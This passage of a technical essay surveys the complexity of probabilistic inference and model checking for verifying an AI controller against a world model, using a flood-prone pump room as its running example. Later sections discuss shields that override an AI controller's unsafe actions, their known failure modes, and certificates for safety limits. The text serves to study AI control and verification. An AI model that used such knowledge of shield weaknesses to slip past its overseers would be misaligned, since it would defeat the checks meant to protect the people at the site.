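Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that this counting problem is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp P"). A fast method for it would also let us quickly count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. Almost no computer scientist expects such a method to exist, but nobody has proved that it can't.

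In October 2026 OpenAI found a better method than many had thought possible. It disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 that deciding whether certain simple formulas have a solution takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. As Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the new algorithm also counts the solutions. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

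2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the constant hidden by the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million facts is about 970,000, compared with a million for going through every world. For a thousand facts it is slightly more than a thousand, so there is no gain. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) predict in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search method that practical solvers already use to find solutions.

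Marra and colleagues point out that those solvers can handle problems with millions of variables. But a solver can stop once it finds one way for the site to flood, whereas a risk calculation has to add up the probabilities of all of them.

### Compiling a model into a circuit

One way to avoid listing the worlds is to compile the formula into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed series of additions and multiplications with the weights as inputs. Let c be the probability of a power cut, c′ the probability of no power cut, and a and b the failure probabilities of the two pumps. The circuit for the pump room is

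P(flood) = c + c′ × a × b

If the site had a thousand pumps and flooded only when all of them were down, the circuit would need a thousand multiplications and one addition. The table of possible worlds would have 2¹⁰⁰¹ rows.

The addition is correct because its two terms describe different worlds, some with a power cut and some without, so the circuit counts no world twice. The multiplications are correct because their factors concern different, independent facts. To build such a circuit, a compiler picks a fact, such as the power cut, and considers separately the cases where it is true and where it is false. It then checks whether the rest of the formula splits into parts that share no facts. If not, it picks another fact.

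Compilation moves most of the computation to the preparation stage. Engineers can compile the model overnight, and the gatekeeper can then check each request by changing the circuit's inputs. To check whether pump A can go out for service, it sets a to 1 and gets 0.01099, as before. To check a range of power-cut probabilities, it runs the circuit once at each end of the range.

The circuit also shows which probabilities affect the flood risk most. Maene and colleagues prove that the rate at which the risk changes with a fact's probability is the count with the fact true minus the count with it false. For the power cut this is 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999, and for a failure of pump A it is 0.01099 − 0.001 = 0.00999. An error in the power-cut probability therefore changes the flood risk about 100 times as much as an equal error in pump A's failure probability, so an auditor should check the electricity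 records first.

However, the circuit can be exponentially large, and then the compiler runs out of time or memory. Its size depends mainly on how many facts the compiler must fix before the rest of the formula splits into independent parts. Suppose a thousand sites lie along a river and each can flood only the next one downstream. Once the compiler fixes the state of one site, the sites above and below it no longer affect each other, so the circuit grows only in proportion to the number of sites.

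Suppose a thousand pumps depend, in different combinations, on 60 shared causes such as power lines, suppliers, maintenance crews and storms. The compiler may have to consider up to 2⁶⁰ combinations of causes, or about 10¹⁸, before it can treat the pumps separately. More pumps would add little computation, but each further shared cause could double it. This is a problem for safety work, because shared causes are often the most important part of the model. Faster hardware helps only partly. Marra and colleagues describe software that rearranges circuits to run in parallel on graphics chips, but the compiler still has to build the circuit first.

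### Radar blips and VP ≠ VNP

For some models, no small circuit exists. One example comes from tracking aircraft by radar, as in Milch's airspace model, when nobody knows which aircraft produced which blip. Suppose two aircraft produced two blips, one each. The table shows how well each blip fits each aircraft's expected position.

| | Blip 1 | Blip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Aircraft B | 0.3 | 0.4 |

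If A produced blip 1 and B produced blip 2, the weight is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The opposite assignment has weight 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If both assignments were equally likely before the radar reading, the probability that A produced blip 1 is 0.24 / 0.27, or 89 per cent. With n aircraft and n blips, the total weight is

PERM = Σ (over all one-to-one assignments σ) a(1, σ(1)) × a(2, σ(2)) × … × a(n, σ(n))

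Mathematicians call this sum the permanent of the table. For 20 aircraft it has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The determinant has the same terms, but half of them have a minus sign, and so much cancels that a computer can calculate it in about n³ steps for an n × n table. The best known upper limit on circuit size for the permanent is about 2ⁿ (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic proved that the permanent has no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The result, known as VP ≠ VNP, settles a conjecture that Valiant made in the late 1970s. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, give Anthropic's lower limit on the size of the circuit as

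2^Ω((log n)^(4/3))

This eventually exceeds every polynomial, though it grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Computers have checked both proofs.

Most compilers produce circuits that only add and multiply non-negative weights. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that such circuits need exponential size to compute the permanent. The new result also covers circuits with subtraction, which might have allowed the cancellation that makes the determinant easy to compute. So no compiler can produce a polynomial-size circuit for the blip problem in general.

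The proof leaves a wide range of possible operation counts. If the hidden constant is 1, the lower bound for a thousand aircraft is about three million operations, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. The best known method would take about 10³⁰¹ operations. Ordinary programs can also do things that arithmetic circuits cannot, such as branch on the digits of a number. Fortnow and Gasarch point out that arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary circuits, and that we do not know whether ordinary programs can solve #P problems in polynomial time.

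A gatekeeper also doesn't need the exact permanent, since an answer within one per cent would be good enough for almost any safety decision. In 2004, Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a randomised method that, with high probability, gets within any chosen percentage of the permanent in polynomial time, as long as no weight is negative. A later version takes very roughly n⁷ steps, or about 3 × 10¹² for 60 aircraft, compared with 10¹⁸ for the exact methods.

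### Treating identical objects as a group

Models with many interchangeable objects allow a different shortcut. Suppose a larger site has 100 identical pumps on one electricity supply, and it floods if more than five are down. There are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of pump failures, but it makes no difference which pumps have failed, only how many. The computer therefore needs just 101 cases, from no failures to 100. If each pump fails with probability f, then

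P(k of n pumps fail) = C(n, k) × fᵏ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pumps out of n. With f = 0.01, more than five pumps fail with probability 0.00053. Adding the risk of a power cut gives a flood probability of 0.0015, which is inside the limit of 0.002. This is lifted inference, which treats interchangeable objects as a group.

The shortcut can also work when objects affect each other. Suppose that each failed pump sprays water and damages each working pump with probability q, independently. With 100 pumps, the model now has 10,000 uncertain facts, 100 for the failures and 9,900 for who damages whom. But if k pumps fail, there are always k(n − k) pairs of a failed and a working pump. The probability that no working pump suffers damage is therefore

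Σ C(n, k) × fᵏ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (1 − q)^(k(n − k)), over k from 0 to n

With f and q both 0.01, the answer is about 53 per cent, and the computer still needs only 101 cases.

Guy Van den Broeck proved in 2011 that lifted inference takes polynomial time whenever each rule has at most two logical variables. As in the example, this works because the computer sorts the objects into types, such as failed and working, and what happens between two objects depends only on their types. In 2021 Ondřej Kuželka extended the result to rules that count, such as "each aircraft produces exactly one blip". Kuželka, with Timothy van Bremen and Jan Tóth, has since added conditions on all the objects together, such as that their connections form a tree or that they are in some order.

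"Polynomial" refers to how the computation grows with the number of objects, and the computation can still grow very rapidly with the number of properties each object has. If every pump has five yes-or-no properties, there are 32 types of pump, and 100 pumps can be distributed among them in about 10³⁰ ways. A straightforward lifted method would be no more practical for this site than checking all the failure patterns was for the simpler one.

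Rules with three variables can be much harder, because knowing the types is no longer enough. It also matters which connections meet at the same object. Paul Beame, Van den Broeck and colleagues showed in 2015 that some of these rules have no polynomial-time method, even if all the objects are interchangeable, unless a widely believed conjecture about counting is false. Not every three-variable rule is hard, but three-variable rules are difficult to avoid. A modeller needs three variables to state that a connection from x to y and one from y to z make a connection from x to z.

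Data about particular objects can also destroy the symmetry. A report that pump 17 has failed is easy to handle, since the computer can put that pump in a group of its own. Data about pairs of objects are much harder to handle, as Van den Broeck and Jesse Davis proved in 2012. In the radar example, if every blip fits every aircraft equally well, with weight w, the permanent is n! × wⁿ, which is easy to compute. But if the operator knows which aircraft could have produced which blips, the number of possible assignments is the permanent of a table of zeros and ones. Valiant proved that computing even this kind of permanent is #P-complete.

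A gatekeeper's model will contain a lot of data about pairs of objects, such as wiring diagrams, road maps and lists of who works with whom. Lifted inference remains practical if these data only sort objects into a few groups. With 100 pumps on three supplies, for example, the computer can count failures separately for each supply, which takes about 40,000 cases. An irregular network has no such groups. Lifted inference is therefore well suited to models of large populations but less suited to a model of one particular site.

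Ge, Juba and colleagues (2026), in *Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning*, avoid calculating the probability itself. Their method starts from constraints on what can happen and how often, adds the claim that it wants to disprove, and looks for a contradiction. For example, suppose we know that pump A is down with probability at most 0.011, and that the site floods only if pump A is down. To disprove that the flood probability is at least 0.012, we can write A and F for the probabilities that pump A is down and that the site floods, and add up

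1000 × (0.011 − A) + 1000 × (A − F) + 1000 × (F − 0.012) = −1

If all the constraints and the claim were true, none of the three terms could be negative, so they could not add up to −1. The equation is a certificate that anyone can check by hand. In general, the multipliers can be sums of squared polynomials, and for polynomials of a fixed degree a computer can search for a certificate in polynomial time. Because of the symmetry between objects, rules with two variables need only two representative pumps, plus any that the rules name, even if the site has infinitely many pumps. A failed search proves little, because a certificate might exist at a higher degree, but a gatekeeper would still have to refuse.

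### How much an estimate costs

Approximation does not always solve the problem. Suppose every fact is uncertain and a program must estimate any formula's probability to within 10 per cent of its true value. The estimate must be above zero if the formula has a solution and exactly zero if it has none, so the program could be used to find out which formulas have solutions. That problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Dan Roth proved in 1996 that approximation remains hard even if the program may occasionally be wrong.

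The simplest way to estimate a risk is to run the model many times with random outcomes and count the floods. For a relative error of about ε, the number of runs has to be around

1 / (ε² × P(flood))

multiplied by a factor that depends on how confident we want to be. For an event with a probability of one in a million and an error of 10 per cent, this gives 10⁸ runs, or nearly 4 × 10⁸ for 95 per cent confidence. The pump room's flood risk of 0.0011 needs only about 350,000. The number of facts in the model does not appear in the formula, so sampling works well for large models if the event is not too rare.

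A gatekeeper that only has to confirm that the risk is below a limit needs fewer runs if the true risk is far below it. About three million runs without the event are enough for a limit of one in a million, as with the self-driving car's miles. But a computer can simulate three million days in minutes if each run is short, and nobody has to risk a real flood.

Sampling fails when the probabilities are extremely small. If a formula with 100 facts is true in only one world, and each fact has probability 0.5, it would take around 10³⁰ samples to hit that world once. Another method uses the solvers that search for single solutions. It adds random conditions that split the worlds into groups of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one group and multiplies by the number of groups to estimate the total. If there are a billion solutions, 20 random yes-or-no conditions leave about a thousand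 in each group, few enough for a solver to list. Maene and colleagues report that the number of solver calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Each call can take exponential time in the worst case, but solvers are usually much faster.

Many systems use faster approximations without any guarantee. One keeps only the k most probable explanations of an event. In the pump room, keeping just the power cut gives a risk of 0.001, which is close to the correct 0.0011. But suppose a site has a thousand independent ways to flood, each with a probability of 0.00001. Keeping ten of them gives a risk of 0.0001, well below the limit of 0.002, while the true risk is 0.00995. Leaving out explanations can only lower the estimate, so any error makes the site look safer than it is.

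Maene and colleagues tested how much guarantees matter in neurosymbolic learning, where a neural network supplies the probabilities and logic combines them. Training such a system requires repeatedly computing the rates of change described above. In one test, a network had to learn to read handwritten digits when given only the sum of two four-digit numbers. Sampling gave useless results for about the first 700 training steps and good ones later, when the network had become more confident and fewer worlds were plausible. Existing approximations without guarantees performed poorly even on problems small enough for exact methods.

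### Limits that tighten and answers that a program can check

A gatekeeper can check whether a risk is below the limit without calculating it exactly. Marra and colleagues recommend "anytime" algorithms, which keep guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability and narrow the gap for as long as there is time. The bounds start at 0 and 1. Whenever the algorithm finds a group of worlds that stay dry, it subtracts their probability from the upper bound, and whenever it finds a group that flood, it adds their probability to the lower bound.

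| Group of worlds | Probability | Result | Range for the flood risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power cut, pump A works | 0.98901 | dry | 0 to 0.01099 |
| No power cut, pump A fails, pump B works | 0.0098901 | dry | 0 to 0.0010999 |

After two steps the upper limit is below 0.002, so the gatekeeper can approve normal operation without examining any floods. If time runs out before the limit is low enough, the gatekeeper refuses approval.

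This approach works particularly well for reliable equipment. Suppose a site has 100 pumps that are all different, so lifted inference is no help, but none has more than a 0.01 probability of failing on a given day. There are about 79 million combinations with at most five failures, and together they account for at least 99.94 per cent of the probability. A computer can check them all and count the rest as floods, which adds at most about 0.0005 to the computed flood risk. If each pump failed one day in ten, covering the same share of the probability would take more than 10²⁰ combinations. The amount of computation depends on how uncertain the facts are as well as how many there are, so a model with a hundred unpredictable human decisions would be far harder to evaluate than one with a hundred reliable pumps.

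The two groups in the table also serve as a short certificate. A checker must confirm that they do not overlap, that their probabilities add up to at least 0.998, and that the site stays dry in both, whatever the remaining facts are. If the rules do not use negation, the last step is easy. The checker can assume that every unlisted failure has happened and apply the rules once, because additional failures can never prevent a flood.

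Certifying an exact answer takes more work. Compilers are complicated, and a bug in one could produce a circuit for a slightly different formula. In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Verified Model Counting* (2023), Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues present a program that takes the output of D4, a leading compiler, and writes a proof that the circuit is equivalent to the original formula. The proof also shows that no addition counts a world twice and that no multiplication combines parts with facts in common. They wrote a checker for these proofs in the proof language Lean and proved the checker correct, so users do not have to trust D4.

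In tests on formulas from the Model Counting Competition, an annual contest, these tools certified all but the largest circuits that D4 produced. This is good evidence that certification adds a manageable amount of computation when compilation works. A circuit too large to build can't be certified, because the proof has to cover the whole circuit.

### What large systems calculated

The best-known attempts to handle large databases use Markov logic. In 2011 the standard software was Alchemy, which often ran out of time or memory before it finished grounding the rules. Niu and colleagues built Tuffy to do the grounding with a database system, since databases are good at finding the combinations of records that fit a rule. On a task of matching duplicate citations, with only 510 objects but 3,800 rules, Alchemy took 23,891 seconds to ground the model and Tuffy took 106. On a task with 51,000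 objects, Alchemy took 3,913 seconds and used 2.8 gigabytes of memory to produce a grounding that filled only 4.8 megabytes, while Tuffy took 40 seconds.

Tuffy also benefited from splitting models into independent parts, much as a compiler does. One model for extracting information from citations split into 5,341 parts. Niu and colleagues calculated that a search that ignored this structure would need at least 2²⁰⁰ more steps to find an equally good answer.

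Its successor, Felix, read 1.8 million documents and built a database of people, organisations and the relations between them. *Scaling Inference for Markov Logic with a Task-Decomposition Approach* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier systems failed on a sample a thousand times smaller. Felix recognises common tasks within a model, such as deciding whether "UCB" and "UC-Berkeley" are the same place, and gives each to a specialised algorithm. It then passes messages between the algorithms until their answers agree as far as possible. It also creates only the data the algorithms need. For the energy company Enron's emails, the complete input for matching names would have had 120 billion entries. Felix matched names in text to Wikipedia entries with a score of 0.80, on a scale where people score 0.90.

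The published experiments at these sizes mostly measure how well the systems find the single most likely world. This suits building a database, where a user wants the best guess for each entry. In the pump room, the most likely world has no power cut and two working pumps, and its probability is 0.979. Floods happen only in less likely worlds, so finding the most likely one does not give the probability of a flood. Tuffy and Felix can also estimate probabilities, but their general-purpose methods do not provide the guaranteed upper limit a gatekeeper needs.

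## Can an AI controller be checked against the model over time?

With a daily flood-risk limit of 0.002, the gatekeeper never allows a pump to be taken out for service, because the risk on a day with only one pump is 0.011. But pumps need servicing, and an operator might accept one risky day in an otherwise normal month. To allow that, the specification has to cover more than one day, and the verifier has to check sequences of actions.

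Suppose the operator asks for a flood probability of at most 0.01 within 30 days. No controller can achieve this at the site, since power cuts alone cause a flood within 30 days with probability 0.03. A limit of 0.05 is more realistic. If both pumps remain available, the risk is 1 − (1 − 0.0011)³⁰, or about 0.032. Taking one pump out for maintenance raises the risk to 0.042 for one day and 0.052 for two, so the controller can take one pump out for only one day under this limit.

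### Computing the worst case

Probabilistic model checking is the standard way to calculate such risks. The model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and, for each action in each state, the probability of every possible next state. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. A ProbLog program could supply the probabilities by calculating how likely each next state is, given the current facts.

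A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains that a typical specification sets a limit on a probability and requires every policy to respect it. Checking every policy covers whatever the AI does, so verification doesn't require understanding the AI.

If the rules allow one day of service in the 30, the pump room needs only three states: flooded, dry with the service day used, and dry with it still available. Let Vₙ(s) be the highest possible probability of a flood within n days, starting from state s. It is 1 if the site has already flooded, and V₀ is 0 if the site is dry. For dry states,

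Vₙ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₙ₋₁(s′), summed over the next states s′

| Days to go | Service day used | Service day available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0110 |
| 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0121 |
| 30 | 0.0325 | 0.0421 |

For example, with two days to go, the site can flood on the day of service, or stay dry that day and flood the next, so the worst-case risk is 0.01099 + 0.98901 × 0.0011 = 0.0121. The verifier needs 30 passes over the states, whereas a controller free to choose every day would have about a billion possible schedules. Such a controller would fail the check because it could take a pump out every day, which gives a risk of 0.28.

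The verifier can also check one particular controller. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model's choices as the policy and uses the model checker Storm to calculate the probability that a property holds. The policy is memoryless, meaning that each choice depends only on the current state. An AI agent that remembers earlier events may act differently in the same state, so its memory would have to become part of the state unless the verifier checks every policy instead.

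### How many states the tools can handle

If a failed pump stays broken until someone repairs it, the model has to track each pump separately. With three conditions per pump (working, failed or out for service), ten pumps have 59,049 states and twenty have about 3.5 billion. This exponential growth is called state explosion. Li, Guo and colleagues think it unlikely that any tool on a conventional computer can avoid it (*Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains*, 2026).

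Li and colleagues tested existing tools on three kinds of system where almost any state can follow any other. The largest that any of them could solve had 10 queues, 16 factories or 17 processors. Their own tool, which runs on a graphics chip, was more than 100 times as fast on each. But if each extra two-state component doubles the work, a hundredfold speedup allows only six or seven more components. One existing tool, Dice, uses weighted model counting, as much of SRL does. It scaled better than Storm's standard engine on the factories but worse on the queues, so SRL's counting methods don't remove the problem either.

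Systems with fewer possible transitions can be much larger and still be checked. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes a friendly competition in which Storm listed all the states of 202 of the 204 test models within 30 minutes each. The organisers had already excluded 25 models that no tool could handle. In another part of the competition, a version of the model checker PRISM solved a game with 17 million states in under two minutes. The same program needed 46 seconds for a game with 50,003 states, so the number of states is only a rough guide to the difficulty.

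Only about 24 yes-or-no facts that can vary freely are enough to produce seventeen million states, but real models have more structure, which tools can exploit. Volk and colleagues' main example, a children's board game, has 22,469 states and nearly 45,000 transitions. Storm can store the transitions as a diagram with 946 nodes, or remove 95 per cent of the states by merging those that behave identically. Even so, Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) note in *UMB* that model checkers now very often list every state in memory.

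### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

An interval model is an MDP whose probabilities are ranges, and the verifier again uses the worst case. If the daily probability of a power cut is between 0.0005 and 0.0015, the 30-day flood risk is at most 0.047 with both pumps available. One day of pump maintenance could raise it to 0.056, so the gatekeeper now has to refuse the maintenance.

Small ranges in a model's probabilities can have large effects over many steps. In the board game, players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard, which takes about 22 rounds. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.631. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face vary between 5/36 and 7/36, the best strategy could guarantee a win probability of only 0.432. If the die favoured the players as much as that range allows, they could win with probability 0.796.

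Ranges also help with state explosion, because they let a modeller merge states that are similar but not identical. Suppose 100 pumps have different daily failure probabilities, between 0.005 and 0.01. An exact model has to record which pumps have failed, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. An interval model can record only how many have failed, which gives 101 states. The interval model's upper limit on the probability that more than five pumps fail in a day is about 0.0005. If half the pumps are at each end of the range, the true probability is about 0.0001, so the interval model overestimates this risk about fivefold.

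A modeller can handle continuous quantities the same way, for example by dividing the water level into bands. Narrower bands give a tighter limit but create more states. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) reports that existing methods of this kind still suffer from state explosion. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how to build such models from samples and notes that the safety margins can add transitions that never occurred in the data.

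Ordinary interval models also don't record when several states depend on the same unknown, such as a supplier's outage rate. A parametric model keeps the rate as a symbol and gives the final probability as a formula in that symbol. But Volk and colleagues found that the formula was very large even for a version of the board game with only 90 states. Storm can avoid writing out the formula, for example by checking a whole region of parameter values at once.

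### Shields

A shield replaces a controller's unsafe actions while the controller runs, so an operator can use one instead of proving in advance that the controller is safe. The original shields aimed to make disaster impossible, which is too strict for a site where every action carries some risk. In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues introduced probabilistic shields, which block an action only if it increases the risk by more than a chosen factor.

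*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that these shields don't guarantee any overall limit, because many acceptable increases can add up. Suppose a shield in the pump room allows any action that raises the 30-day risk by at most 0.01. One day of service raises it by slightly less than that, so the shield allows service every day. The total risk is then 0.28, more than five times the limit.

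Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can keep every controller within the limit without ever interfering with one that is already safe. Suppose it rains at a site with probability 0.5, the controller can either act safely or flood the site with certainty, and the limit on the probability of flooding is also 0.5. A controller that floods the site only in the rain is within the limit, and so is one that floods it only in dry weather, but one that does both is not. If it rains and the controller is about to flood the site, whether the shield should intervene depends on what the controller would have done in dry weather, which the shield never observes.

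*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless proves that its shields accept exactly the safe policies, even when the probabilities are known only to lie within given sets. Both results can hold only if these shields get more information than the actions so far. For example, a controller might have to declare in advance how it will divide its allowed risk between rainy and dry weather.

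Heck and colleagues instead accept some interference. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then consider adding other actions from the controller's logs one by one. They keep an addition only if even the worst controller the shield would then allow stays within the limit. They update the shield only between runs, because updating it during a run can let an unsafe controller through, even if each version of the shield is safe.

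In one test, a delivery drone that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 0.24, above the limit of 0.2. A shield that capped the increase in risk per action blocked nothing. The new shield brought the risk down to 0.2 and allowed 66 per cent of the drone's actions, while a shield that permitted only the safest actions allowed 21 per cent. With a limit of 0.05, the new shield allowed only 26 per cent. The test models had 15 to 87,000 states, and the shields could check at least 700 actions per second. Speed at run time is therefore not the main obstacle, but the verifier still has to analyse the whole model beforehand.

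A shield must also know the current state. Marra and colleagues caution that its guarantees depend on assumptions about perception. If a sensor reports that pump B is working when it has failed, the shield may approve a service that floods the site. Volk and colleagues note that verification is undecidable in general when a controller can observe only part of the state. A verifier can still get a valid upper limit on the risk by assuming that the controller sees everything. But this assumption is not safe for showing that a fallback policy works, because the real fallback might lack the information it needs.

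### Certificates

A model checker, like a circuit compiler, may contain bugs that a certificate can catch. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025), the model checker Storm produces a certificate that assigns a number to every state. To confirm an upper limit on the worst-case risk, a certificate checker verifies that the number is 1 in every bad state and that, in every other state, it is at least as high as the average of the next states' numbers for every action. Taken together, the rows of the pump-room table would pass this check.

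Chatterjee and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify that such certificates are sound, and generated a checker from the verified definitions. They certified 396 of 447 test problems. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually timed out for models with more than ten million. In these tests, rounding errors made many certificates from a standard algorithm invalid. No proof yet covers the step that turns a readable model into a list of states.

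A certificate that stores one number per state grows in proportion to the number of states in the model. A supermartingale certificate uses a function of the state instead, so it can cover infinitely many states. A supermartingale is a quantity that does not increase on average, like the inverse posterior in Bengio and colleagues' proof about cautious theories.

Suppose the water in a deep sump is 12 centimetres below the pump-room floor. Every hour it falls by one centimetre with probability 0.6 or rises by one with probability 0.4. When the water is d centimetres below the floor, let

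V(d) = (2/3)ᵈ

A fall multiplies V by 2/3 and a rise multiplies it by 3/2, so its average after an hour is (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2) × V = V. Since V never grows on average and equals 1 when the water reaches the floor, the probability of a flood is at most its starting value, (2/3)¹², or 0.0077. This is below 0.01, however long the site operates. (A real sump has a bottom, below which the water cannot fall. If it is 40 centimetres below the floor, this adds at most about 0.00001 over 30 days.)

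The checker only has to confirm one line of arithmetic. For a complicated system, guessing the right function is much harder, so researchers train neural networks to represent it. A second program looks for counterexamples, which are states where the function grows on average, and the next round of training uses them. Ammann wants to store such certificates alongside the world models they certify. In reinforcement learning, an agent often learns a value function that estimates future results from each state, and *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about using such functions as certificates.

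Checking that a neural network meets the condition everywhere can still take a lot of computation. A common method tests the network on a grid of points and bounds how much its output can change between them. With 100 points per quantity, two quantities need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. The theory can also be wrong. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan, which showed that almost-sure safety guarantees for one related type of certificate do not hold. This is a good reason to have a computer check the theory as well as the certificate.

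### What AI theorem proving changes

In May 2026, Ammann thought it might not be feasible to find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and considered neural certificates a promising alternative. By late that year, AI systems had produced computer-checked proofs of major open problems such as VP ≠ VNP, so finding a proof was much less often the obstacle. AI can now search for both closed-form proofs and neural certificates, and the tools ARIA's programme is building should help.

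This could weaken the argument from state explosion. Listing states is only one way to prove a limit, and the one-line proof about the sump covers infinitely many states. An AI might notice that only the number of failed pumps matters, or that two parts of a site cannot affect each other, and prove a result for any number of pumps. Until now, people have had to find many of these shortcuts themselves.

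But a model may have no shortcuts, for example if its pumps depend on many shared causes in irregular combinations. The hardness of exact inference suggests that some models have no short proofs, so a better prover would not find one for those models.

The limit also has to be true in the model, and the certificate has to be tight enough to prove it. In the sump example, V(d) = 0.7ᵈ is also a valid certificate, but it only proves a limit of 0.014, which is above 0.01. An AI could replace it with the better function. But if the water starts only 11 centimetres below the floor, the true risk is 0.0116, so no certificate can prove a limit of 0.01. For finite MDPs, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that a certificate exists for every true limit of the kinds they study. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) pursues this kind of completeness for a broad class of properties over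 unlimited time. Even if a suitable function exists, though, it may be too complicated for anyone to write down or check.

The gatekeeper's approval also has to expire, because in the original pump room small daily risks add up to more than 0.05 after 47 days, even with both pumps in service. A site that passes every 30-day check still has about one chance in three of flooding within a year, so an operator concerned about annual risk has to set an annual limit. The sump can have a much longer guarantee because the water tends to fall back to a safe level. Sceptics who expect guarantees to hold only for short periods are right about systems where risk keeps accumulating, unless the hazards are extremely rare.

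Better proofs also make the numbers in the model more important. The sump meets its limit of 0.01 only if the hourly probability of a rise is at most 0.405. The proof takes one line, but if the true probability is 0.4, the engineers would typically need about three years of hourly records to be 95 per cent confident that it is no higher than 0.405.

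## Can such models be learned from data?

The sump model depends on one unknown number, which engineers can estimate by counting the hours when the water rose. A larger world model has many such numbers, and someone also has to find its rules. Parameter learning (called weight learning in Markov logic) finds the numbers for a given set of rules. Structure learning, which finds the rules themselves, is much harder because the learner has to fit new numbers to every candidate set of rules before it can compare the sets.

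### Learning probabilities and weights

If the records cover every basic fact, a ProbLog program is easy to fit. If pump A failed on 11 of the last 1,000 days, the best estimate for `fails(a)` is 0.011. Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, call this case trivial, but point out that more realistic programs also contain facts that nobody observes. Suppose the site has no electricity records. On a day when both pumps are down, the pump program gives a probability of 0.91 that the power was out. A learning algorithm can count that day as 0.91 of a power cut, re-estimate every probability from such fractional counts, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. Each round requires inference, and the final estimates can be wrong.

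Markov logic requires inference even when the records are complete. The learner looks for the weights that make the recorded world x as probable as possible. The logarithm of the probability formula is

log P(x) = Σ wᵢnᵢ(x) − log Z

where nᵢ(x) is again the number of true copies of formula i. To see how a small change in wᵢ affects this, we need the slope of log Z. Since Z adds up exp(Σ wⱼnⱼ(x′)) over all worlds x′, its logarithm has the slope

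∂ log Z / ∂wᵢ = Σ nᵢ(x′) P(x′) = E[nᵢ]

which is the number of true copies that the model expects. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

∂ log P(x) / ∂wᵢ = nᵢ(x) − E[nᵢ]

If the data contain more true copies of a formula than the model predicts, the formula's weight should go up. Suppose that three of a site's 100 pumps have failed and the model's only formula is `fails(p)` with weight w. The expected number of failures is 100 × σ(w), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns log odds into a probability. The best weight makes this number equal to 3, so σ(w) = 0.03 and w is about −3.5.

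That was easy because the pumps were independent. If a second formula makes neighbouring pumps tend to fail together, the expected count is a sum over 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, and it changes whenever the learner adjusts a weight. Each learning step then requires solving an inference problem like the ones a gatekeeper has to solve.

One shortcut replaces the expected count with the count in the single most likely world. Lowd and Domingos, in *Efficient Weight Learning for Markov Logic Networks*, describe this as the leading method of its time for learning weights that predict some facts from others. The shortcut is unsuitable for rare events. If the records contain one power cut in 1,000 days, the most likely world has no power cuts when the weight is negative and 1,000 when it is positive. The weight therefore oscillates around zero and never settles at the correct value of −6.9. Lowd and Domingos also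 found that learning was very slow because the counts differ between formulas. A step that suits a formula with ten copies is far too large for one with a million.

Another shortcut is pseudo-likelihood, which Richardson and Domingos adopted after finding it too slow to estimate the expected counts by sampling, as Kok and Domingos (2005), in *Learning the Structure of Markov Logic Networks*, recount. The learner maximises

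Σ log P(xₗ | every other fact in x), over all facts l

Each term compares two worlds that differ in a single fact, so Z cancels and the learner needs no inference.

The drawback is that pseudo-likelihood trains the weights to predict one fact when all the others are known, whereas a gatekeeper has to predict a flood when almost everything about tomorrow is unknown. Suppose only power cuts stop the two pumps, so they always stop together. Each pump's state then predicts the other's perfectly. A model with a strong enough link between them gets a nearly perfect pseudo-likelihood whether its probability of both being down is one in a thousand or one in two. The true likelihood would easily distinguish these models, and the gatekeeper needs that probability to predict a flood.

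### Searching for rules

Kok and Domingos developed an algorithm that learns both the rules and the weights of a Markov logic network. It starts with formulas about single facts, such as `down(p)`, and tries adding one condition at a time. After each addition, it refits the weights and checks whether the pseudo-likelihood, minus a penalty for longer rules, has improved. The faster version keeps a few of the best candidates at each length and adds the best rule it finds. The more thorough version adds all the good short rules before it tries longer ones.

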